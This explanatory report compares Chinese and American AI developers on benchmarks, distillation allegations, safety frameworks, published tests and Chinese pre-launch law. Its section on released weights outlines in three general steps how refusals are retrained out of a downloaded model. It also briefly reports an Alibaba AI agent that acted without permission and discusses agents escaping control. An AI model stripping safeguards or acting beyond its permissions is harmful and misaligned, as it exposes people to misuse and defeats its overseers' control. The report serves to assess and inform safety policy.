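The claim that GLM-5 closely matched Opus 4.5 in real-world programming came from Zhipu itself, according to Caixin Global (2026). Zhipu's best-known evidence was the model's score on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software.

Zhipu published the SWE-bench scores in the table, as reported in Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. The other scores come from DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5 Scales Up*. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines several tests into its Intelligence Index. In the Code Arena, people compare the work of two models and vote for the better one.

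| Test | Who judged | GLM-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Zhipu published the scores | 77.8% | 76.2% | 75.4% | 80.9% (Opus 4.5) |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | 50 | – | 51 | 53 (Opus 4.6) |
| Code Arena | Human voters | 1449 | Tied with GLM-5 | – | 1567 (Opus 4.6) |

GLM-5 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 1.6 points on SWE-bench, but human voters rated the two equally. These results also put GLM-5 ahead of GPT-5.2, which is a little odd because TIME wrote only that GLM-5 had approached GPT-5.2 in coding. TIME may have been looking at other tests.

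GLM-5 trailed Anthropic by more than TIME's wording suggests. Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, which led GLM-5 by 118 points in the Code Arena. On the arena's Elo scale, a lead of that size means voters would prefer Opus 4.6 about two times out of three.

### The newest models in late 2026

Zhipu's models improved quickly in the spring. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June on a revised version of the index, 11 points more than GLM-5.1, which is the same size, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). GLM-5.2 also used about 43,000 output tokens per task, up from 26,000 for GLM-5.1, so some of the gain probably came from longer reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 and GPT-5.5 scored 55 on the same version of the index, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

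The Chinese models looked strongest in August. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* ranked GLM-5.3 eighth of 181 models on the index, with a score of 60. 华尔街见闻's *Artificial Analysis榜单* reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max took first place in the firm's separate ranking for agent tasks on 6 August, ahead of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

User votes from the end of that month also showed a small gap. Claude Fable 5 led the general leaderboard of Arena, a site where users vote without knowing which model wrote which answer, with a rating of 1508. GLM-5.3 had 1482 and Qwen3.8-Max had 1479, 王 reported for the technology site IT之家. Those ratings imply that voters would choose GLM-5.3 over Claude Fable 5 about 46% of the time. But the much smaller GLM-5.3-Flash was only nine points behind GLM-5.3, so these votes may not separate models well on difficult work.

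On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its index with a harder version, and the gap grew. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max three weeks later. The model's score in the table comes from TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

| Model | Company | Score on version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
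| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 32 |

**Qwen4-Max was 15 points behind the October leader, and GLM-5.3 was 26 points behind.** Even Anthropic's small model, Haiku 5.5, beat GLM-5.3. Opus 5.5 also beat it at its low effort setting, scoring 35 at a cost of $0.98 per task. American companies have released newer models since October, so the gap may have grown.

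GLM-5.3's score fell from 60 to 32 because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, not because the model got worse. Private questions or hidden answers now make up 60% of the index. 杨 (2026) argued in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that the change removed points that models had gained by preparing for public tests. That probably explains part of the drop, but Artificial Analysis also added harder scientific and coding work, so the totals cannot show how much each change mattered.

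The gap also varies widely between tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on command-line tasks. On a related test of scientific research tasks, it scored 34%, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and most open-weight models scored under 10%.

These results don't cover GLM-5.4, released in late November, which can interpret images as well as text, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). 吕's *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (2026) reported that Zhipu's managers expected to release a much larger model, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in December.

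Doubao is the hardest of the three to assess, because the main published results come from ByteDance. In June the company said Doubao 2.1 Pro had the highest score on GDPval, a test of office and professional tasks, and was in the top group on a new test, Agents' Last Exam (杨, 2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*). ByteDance pointed out that developers had not had time to tune their models for the new test, which is a fair argument in its favour.

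*字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) reports a more cautious view from inside ByteDance. Zhu Wenjia, a manager of its Seed research team, said on 3 December that the company still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic by a fairly clear margin. This admission is better evidence than a favourable score in a launch announcement, because Zhu had little reason to understate ByteDance's position.

### Why a developer's own tests can flatter its model

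A developer can run many tests and publish the best results. Suppose a model has only a 20% chance of beating a stronger competitor on any one test. If the developer runs 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one win is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. Real tests overlap, which lowers the figure, but a developer can still nearly always find a win to advertise.

The developer also chooses which models to compare its own with. Zhipu compared GLM-5 with Opus 4.5 but left out the newer Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI had released them only days before. The omission still made GLM-5 look closer to the leading models.

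A model's score also depends on its effort setting. Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher on the October index at maximum effort than at low effort, but cost ten times as much to run. A developer could skew a comparison in its own favor by running its model at full effort and a competitor's at a lower setting.

Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, on purpose or by accident. A model that has seen the answers may score well without being able to solve similar problems. Independent testing removes this risk only if the questions are private.

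When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, it said the model had outscored Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in coding tests (EconoTimes, *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests*, 2026). On the Artificial Analysis index, however, it scored three points below Kimi. Both results can be right, because coding accounts for only a quarter of the index, but a customer who read only Alibaba's announcement would have ranked the two Chinese models in the wrong order for general work.

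### How to express a gap in months

People often say that Chinese models are a certain number of months behind. The calculation takes a Chinese model's score and finds the first American model that did at least as well on the same test. The lag is the time between the two releases:

lag = release date of the Chinese model − date when an American model first reached its score

Zhipu's GLM-5, released on 11 February 2026, scored 77.8% on SWE-bench. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had passed that score in November 2025. If no American model had done so earlier, GLM-5 was about three months behind the best American models on that test.

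An invented example shows why points and months can give different impressions. Suppose the best American scores in one year were:

| Month | Best American score |
|---|---|
| January | 40 |
| April | 46 |
| July | 52 |
| October | 58 |

A Chinese model that comes out in October and scores 46 is 12 points, or six months, behind American models. If American models had improved half as fast, the same 12-point gap would be a lag of a year.

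The lag also depends on how it is calculated. A Chinese model with a score of 49 would be three months behind if the lag is counted from July, when the first American model reached 49. It would be four and a half months behind if the lag is counted from the middle of May, when a straight line drawn between the April and July scores crosses 49.

The scores must also come from the same version of a test. Comparing GLM-5.3's 32 points in October with American scores from an earlier index would greatly exaggerate its lag. To avoid this, Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index in October that puts the main language models since November 2022 on a single scale.

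The firm's October announcement gave the Chinese models' gap in points, not months. A single figure in months would hide how much the gap varied between tests, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead on one of the nine and far behind on others. Release dates would also distort that figure, because a company may finish a model long before the public can use it.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers everywhere use it, often to make a small, cheap model from a large one. Its two main forms require very different access to the teacher.

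A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In the classic form of distillation, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. Its loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible, is:

L₁ = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, earlier tokens) · log q(v | x, earlier tokens)

Here x is the question, t runs over the positions in the answer, and v runs over the vocabulary. p is the teacher's probability for token v, and q is the student's. The loss is smallest when q equals p at every position.

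A customer who uses a model through an API normally gets only the written answer. The student can then learn to predict the tokens that the teacher actually wrote, y₁, y₂ and so on:

L₂ = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

Suppose someone asks what to cook tonight, and the teacher gives "pasta" a probability of 70%, "rice" 25% and "soup" 5%. The student starts with 50%, 30% and 20%. Its classic loss is about 0.87, which falls to a minimum of about 0.75 when its probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher outputs only "pasta", the second loss starts at −log 0.5, or about 0.69, and falls to zero when the student always answers "pasta", so the student gets no information that rice was a reasonable second choice.

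Asking the same question many times would help. In a hundred answers, the teacher would write "pasta" about 70 times, and the second loss would average close to the first. But this quickly becomes expensive, and long answers have too many possible texts to collect.

The classic form transfers more information from each example, including the teacher's uncertainty. It requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and usually a shared vocabulary, so it suits a company that is shrinking its own model or working from an open-weight one. The API form can transfer anything that appears in the teacher's text, such as facts, writing style, working code, the order in which an agent uses its tools, or step-by-step reasoning if the teacher displays it. It also transfers the teacher's mistakes. Neither form copies the teacher's weights, and a small student may lack the capacity to learn everything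 in the answers.

Chinese researchers have published examples of the API form. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

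Alibaba's researchers described doing something similar in an April 2025 paper. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, scored and improved the answers, and then trained smaller Qwen models on them. The paper is good evidence that Alibaba has trained some Qwen models on the outputs of American ones. It is much weaker evidence about Alibaba's flagship models, which came later and had to learn far more than extra languages.

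### What the American agencies allege

On 23 April, four days before the date on TIME's list, the White House accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Zhipu (which the agencies call Z.AI) of the same practice. It did not name ByteDance.

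The agencies allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting by late 2024. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew. They also say the companies used intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and breached the American companies' terms of use.

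The claims about Alibaba and Zhipu are fairly specific:

- **Alibaba.** The agencies allege that in late 2025 it distilled several Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its models' programming, customer-service conversations and image creation, among other skills.
- **Zhipu.** They allege that by the middle of 2026 it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, as Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, also reported.

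The lists of models and skills are still allegations. In their summary and their account of Alibaba, the agencies give no request records, no examples of copied answers and no explanation of how they counted the tokens, so outsiders cannot check a claim about Alibaba from these passages alone. The agencies may well have such evidence, since American AI companies can see the requests that reach their servers. They may have withheld it because publishing it could help others avoid detection.

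The dates for DeepSeek also look wrong. The agencies include GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they do not say so.

Zhipu released GLM-5 before GPT-5.5 came out, so GPT-5.5's outputs cannot explain the results that TIME praised, though they could have contributed to GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3. Claude Opus is a more plausible teacher for GLM-5, but the allegation covers everything up to mid-2026, so it does not establish when the distillation began.

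"Billions of tokens" is a small amount compared with the data used to train a base model. Zhipu trained the base version of GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, and five billion would be less than 0.02% of that. But in the later stages of training, a few thousand good examples can change how a model works, as the Shanghai researchers hoped. At $50 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Fable 5, five billion tokens would cost $250,000, less than a thousandth of what Zhipu spent on research in the first half of the year. The agencies' claim that distillation saves companies time and money is therefore easy to believe, whatever one thinks of their evidence.

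### The Chinese replies and ByteDance's refusal

Chinese officials had defended distillation before the agencies named anyone. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no firm commitment, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment in November.

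The Foreign Ministry's remarks in May about independent innovation, which CGTN reported, came four months before the agencies' accusations and so were not a reply to them.

Distillation itself is legal, which gives the Chinese defence some force, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. Breaking a contract, stealing intellectual property and using a common research method are different things, and officials on both sides tend to discuss whichever supports their case.

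ByteDance took a different position from the companies on the list. Its leaders told the Seed team in July that it would not distil other companies' models, and in August DoNews' *字节Seed* carried reports that the founder, Zhang Yiming, opposed the practice even if avoiding it hurt the company in the short term. The agencies left ByteDance off their list, which fits this policy but does not prove that the company never distilled others' models, especially as the allegations go back to 2024.

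Zhu explained the decision in December. He said distillation was the easiest way to release a fairly strong model within a few months, but he expected it to become less useful as models did more of their reasoning internally, in a form that people could not read. He also objected that distillation hides mistakes. If a team adds trillions of tokens of distilled data late in training, the model improves quickly, but the team can no longer tell whether its own earlier work was good.

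Refusing to distil probably makes catching up more expensive. 邓 and 张 cite a Bloomberg report from May that ByteDance was considering raising its 2026 capital spending to $70 billion, nearly three times the $24 billion AI budget that Caixin reported. At that level, Amazon's planned spending would be about three times ByteDance's instead of nine times.

### Is distillation the main reason for China's progress?

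An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said distillation was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

ByteDance's experience offers some support for the American view. It has far more money than Zhipu but admits it is clearly behind the leaders, and the August reports attributed its slower progress partly to its refusal to distil. Zhipu also credits all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to the later stages of training, where distilled answers are most useful. But ByteDance may be behind for other reasons, and those later stages also include practice on tasks that a computer can mark without a teacher model.

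There is better evidence that distillation does not fully explain how good the Chinese models are. Qwen3.8-Max beat Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 in the August agent ranking, which would be difficult for a model that had only learned to imitate them. A distilled model can surpass the one it learned from by learning from several models or training further, but then the extra training deserves some of the credit. Chinese companies have also published technical advances, such as DeepSeek's sparse attention.

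The direct way to settle the dispute would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the results. Only the developers could do this, and it would be very expensive for a large model. Zhu's complaint suggests that even they often don't know how much distillation contributed to their models. The two sources' claim that it was one factor among several is therefore easier to defend than the official's claim that it was the main one, although the two sources may have their own interest in playing it down.

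How much the gap narrowed in 2026 is also uncertain. GLM-5 was three points behind Opus 4.6 in February, and GLM-5.2 was five points behind Opus 4.8 in June. These scores come from different versions of the index, but they show little sign of Zhipu catching up in those months, and the October results were much worse.

American companies also borrow from Chinese ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers that build products on Chinese open-weight models, which the models' licences generally allow. American companies may also have borrowed design ideas. In October 2025 ByteDance researchers published Ouro, a looped model like GLM-5.4, and 邓 and 张 mention later reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a similar design. OpenAI could have arrived at it independently, since looping was not a new idea.

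## What the three companies have promised and published on safety

A mistake in a widely used model reaches many people, so the influence that put ByteDance, Alibaba and Zhipu on TIME's list is also a reason to ask how they test their models. If Doubao's 200 million daily users each asked five questions a day, it would give a billion answers. If one in a million of those were dangerous, such as advice to mix two cleaning products that together produce a poisonous gas, Doubao would give a thousand dangerous answers a day.

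ByteDance could correct such a mistake quickly, because every question goes to its servers. It can retrain the model, add a filter or switch off a feature, as it did when people used Seedance to imitate real faces. Alibaba and Zhipu can do the same for their apps and APIs, but not for copies of their models that others have downloaded.

### Why released weights are harder to control

A company cannot recall weights once it has published them. If Alibaba found a serious fault in a Qwen model, it could release a corrected version, but anyone with the old one could keep running it. Many derivative models would probably have the same fault, and Alibaba has no list of the people who use them.

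People can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards. A model learns to refuse harmful requests late in its training, largely from examples and feedback that favour refusals. Someone with the weights can continue the training on examples where the model complies:

1. They collect harmful requests and write a helpful answer to each.
2. They train the model to predict those answers, which makes compliance more likely and refusal less likely.
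3. They run the altered model on their own or rented computers, where the developer's filters cannot block a request.

This takes far less computing than the original training, because the model already has the knowledge and the retraining only has to remove its refusals. GLM-5's size offers some protection, since it needs eight large chips, but people can rent those by the hour. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data would be a more lasting safeguard, because users would have to supply the missing knowledge themselves.

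The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, compares how AI companies handle this problem. By June, Zhipu had released the full weights of its flagship, while Alibaba had released only those of less powerful models. Neither they nor DeepSeek nor Mistral had built in protection against retraining. Alibaba has since released the weights of one flagship, Qwen3.8-Max.

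Open weights also have a safety benefit, since outside researchers can examine the model directly.

### Signed commitments and missing frameworks

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. All of TIME's ten companies signed except Alibaba, ByteDance and Hugging Face. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

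A safety framework explains what a company will do if its models become dangerous. For instance, the company might require strong safeguards before it releases any model that can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. In Seoul the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

**Zhipu has not kept its Seoul promise to publish a framework.** In July 2026, 17 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute reported that the company still had none. Mistral, which made the same promise, had none either. Alibaba also had no framework, but it had not made the promise.

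Alibaba and Zhipu also signed the AI Safety Commitments, a Chinese pledge that an industry alliance organised in December 2024. Signatories agree, among other things, to test models with simulated attacks and be more open about risks. It is less clear whether ByteDance signed. The institute's reviewers gave companies without a framework a little credit for signing commitments, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic".

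The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that Zhipu said it was working on a plan for the most extreme risks. In the next edition, half a year later, the reviewers still found little sign of a credible strategy at Zhipu or Alibaba, and they described leaving the matter entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

American companies have published more but have weakened some of their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have replaced it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Alphabet's AI laboratory) and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain limits. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

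### Safety tests published with the models

Chinese companies rarely publish safety results for individual models. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including all three on TIME's list, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and nine had one by launch. They found no safety disclosure for 813.

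The percentage is low partly because these companies release so many models. Alibaba alone has released hundreds, many of them small variants that may not each need a full safety report. But releasing many models does not excuse launching a flagship without one. The companies may also have run tests that they kept private.

Zhipu probably did so with GLM-5. It told the institute that the released version was the one that had gone through the final round of safety tests, but it did not publish details of those tests. The technical report includes a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can find weaknesses in real software. Zhipu presented this as evidence of the model's ability and did not discuss whether criminals could use it. The company also said it had not commissioned outside testing before release.

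The institute found no published tests of dangerous capabilities for Alibaba's flagship, Qwen 3.5 Max, and no mention of outside testing before launch. Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey. But the reviewers praised the company for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their users' intentions. They also thought it had properly handled an incident in which an Alibaba AI agent acted without permission.

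Much less is known about ByteDance, because the institute does not assess it and the SemiAnalysis figures combine nine companies. Its response to the Seedance complaints shows that it will restrict a product after launch, but is poor evidence of how carefully it tests Doubao before launch or whether it has a private plan for dangerous capabilities.

CAICT, a research institute under the Chinese industry ministry, runs outside safety evaluations of AI models. It found that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. The passage ChinAI quotes does not name the model, so the result is more useful to researchers than to a customer choosing between Qwen and GLM.

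The American companies' testing has gaps too. None of the nine companies in the index had an independent review of its safety evaluations, and none had run a controlled trial of whether its current flagship model helped people do harm.

### The AI Safety Index

The institute published its newest index in July 2026, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. It covers seven of TIME's ten companies, leaving out Amazon, ByteDance and Hugging Face, and adds DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI. The institute chose companies mainly by their models' strength on the Arena leaderboard in April, along with their continued investment and region.

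Its staff collected public documents, test results and news reports on 37 indicators, and sent each company a survey. Five companies answered, including Zhipu. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. Not every expert graded every area. The overall score is the average of the six area grades, on the American scale where an A is worth 4, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0.

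The Future of Life Institute gave these grades to the companies on TIME's list:

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
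| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from future AI, including systems that people can no longer control. It was the industry's weakest area.

The gap of 0.01 between Zhipu and Alibaba is meaningless. Both scored lower than in December 2025, when Zhipu had 1.12 and Alibaba 0.98, and both fell to an F in risk assessment. The institute has since added two indicators and a new reviewer, which may explain some of the decline.

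### Does the index treat Chinese companies fairly?

One objection is that the index rewards companies for publishing documents. A company that tests carefully but says little will score badly, and the institute admits that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It also cannot check companies' claims independently. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's own survey.

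The grades for current harms, which depend more on how models perform, support this objection. Zhipu and Alibaba each got a C-, one step below OpenAI and Alphabet and well above Meta. Their overall grades are much worse because they publish so little about their plans, tests and governance.

Critics can also argue that the index undervalues legal duties. Chinese companies follow legal rules where American companies have often relied on voluntary promises, so the Chinese firms may see less need for frameworks of their own. The institute accepts that this may partly explain why they make fewer commitments.

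But the institute gave its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each area, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. It also wrote that the ratings of Zhipu and Alibaba come largely from Chinese regulation and little from the companies' own leadership on safety. Chinese law therefore seems to have raised their grades, and the objection about published documents is the stronger of the two.

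Tests of the models themselves avoid both problems. The institute collected the following results in May. Higher scores are better on all but the last test, where lower is better.

| Test | GLM-5.1 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety, on harmful requests and bias | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| AIR-Bench, on requests that break laws or company policies | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
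| TrustLLM, on truthfulness, privacy and other qualities | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Hazardous virology questions not refused | 98.4% | 99.5% | 84.0% | 42.3% |

The Chinese models did as well as the American ones on most ordinary safety tests. Qwen had the best HELM Safety score of the eight companies with results, and GLM had the best AIR-Bench score. But both models refused almost none of the expert questions about viruses that specialists thought they should refuse. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than Qwen on these questions. Answers to them can also help legitimate researchers, and a model that doesn't refuse may still give a wrong or useless answer.

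A newer set of tests may make such comparisons easier. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The tests include common tricks for getting round refusals, which matter because people who want to misuse a model rarely give up after one attempt.

### What Chinese law requires before launch

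China regulates public chatbots more directly than it regulates the models behind them. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. A company such as ByteDance has to do several things before it opens a chatbot to the Chinese public:

1. It checks its training data and keeps records of where the data came from.
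2. It tests the chatbot's answers, including whether it refuses forbidden requests.
3. It files its security assessment and details of its algorithm with the authorities.
4. It sets up labels that identify AI-generated content.

A technical standard explains how to do the assessment. Companies do not strictly have to follow it, but regulators use it to judge whether they have met the binding rules. The early 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The first group includes political offences as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. A chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones.

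Depending on the law, a company that violates these requirements can be fined up to 50 million yuan (about $7.5 million) or 5% of its turnover, and regulators can suspend its service or remove its app from app stores. Regulators also check products after launch. In 2025 a Chinese cybersecurity body found that Zhipu's chatbot app had collected more information than users had authorised.

The review mostly concerns what a chatbot tells the public. It covers some severe misuse indirectly, because requests for help with a terrorist attack count as forbidden content. But a model that refuses an obvious request for a weapon can still help a trained biologist with a technical problem, as the virology results suggest.

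According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule explicitly deals with the gravest risks from advanced models. No recommended national standard in force by mid-2026 did so either. Government guidance calls for regular tests for loss of control and for measures against the misuse of AI in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons among the dangerous abilities of large models, but its detailed testing requirement covers only cyberattacks. Shenzhen has a binding rule on assessing high-risk AI, but it does not apply to Zhipu in Beijing or Alibaba in Zhejiang.

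The Interim Measures also exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering a service to the public in China. They therefore do little about an AI agent that escapes control inside a company's laboratory, or about a foreign user who removes the safeguards from a downloaded Qwen or GLM model.

On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported. The life cycle includes training and internal use as well as public launch, so the standards could apply much earlier than the present chatbot review. They would still need to include tests for dangerous capabilities and rules for releasing weights to deal with the risks that review leaves out.
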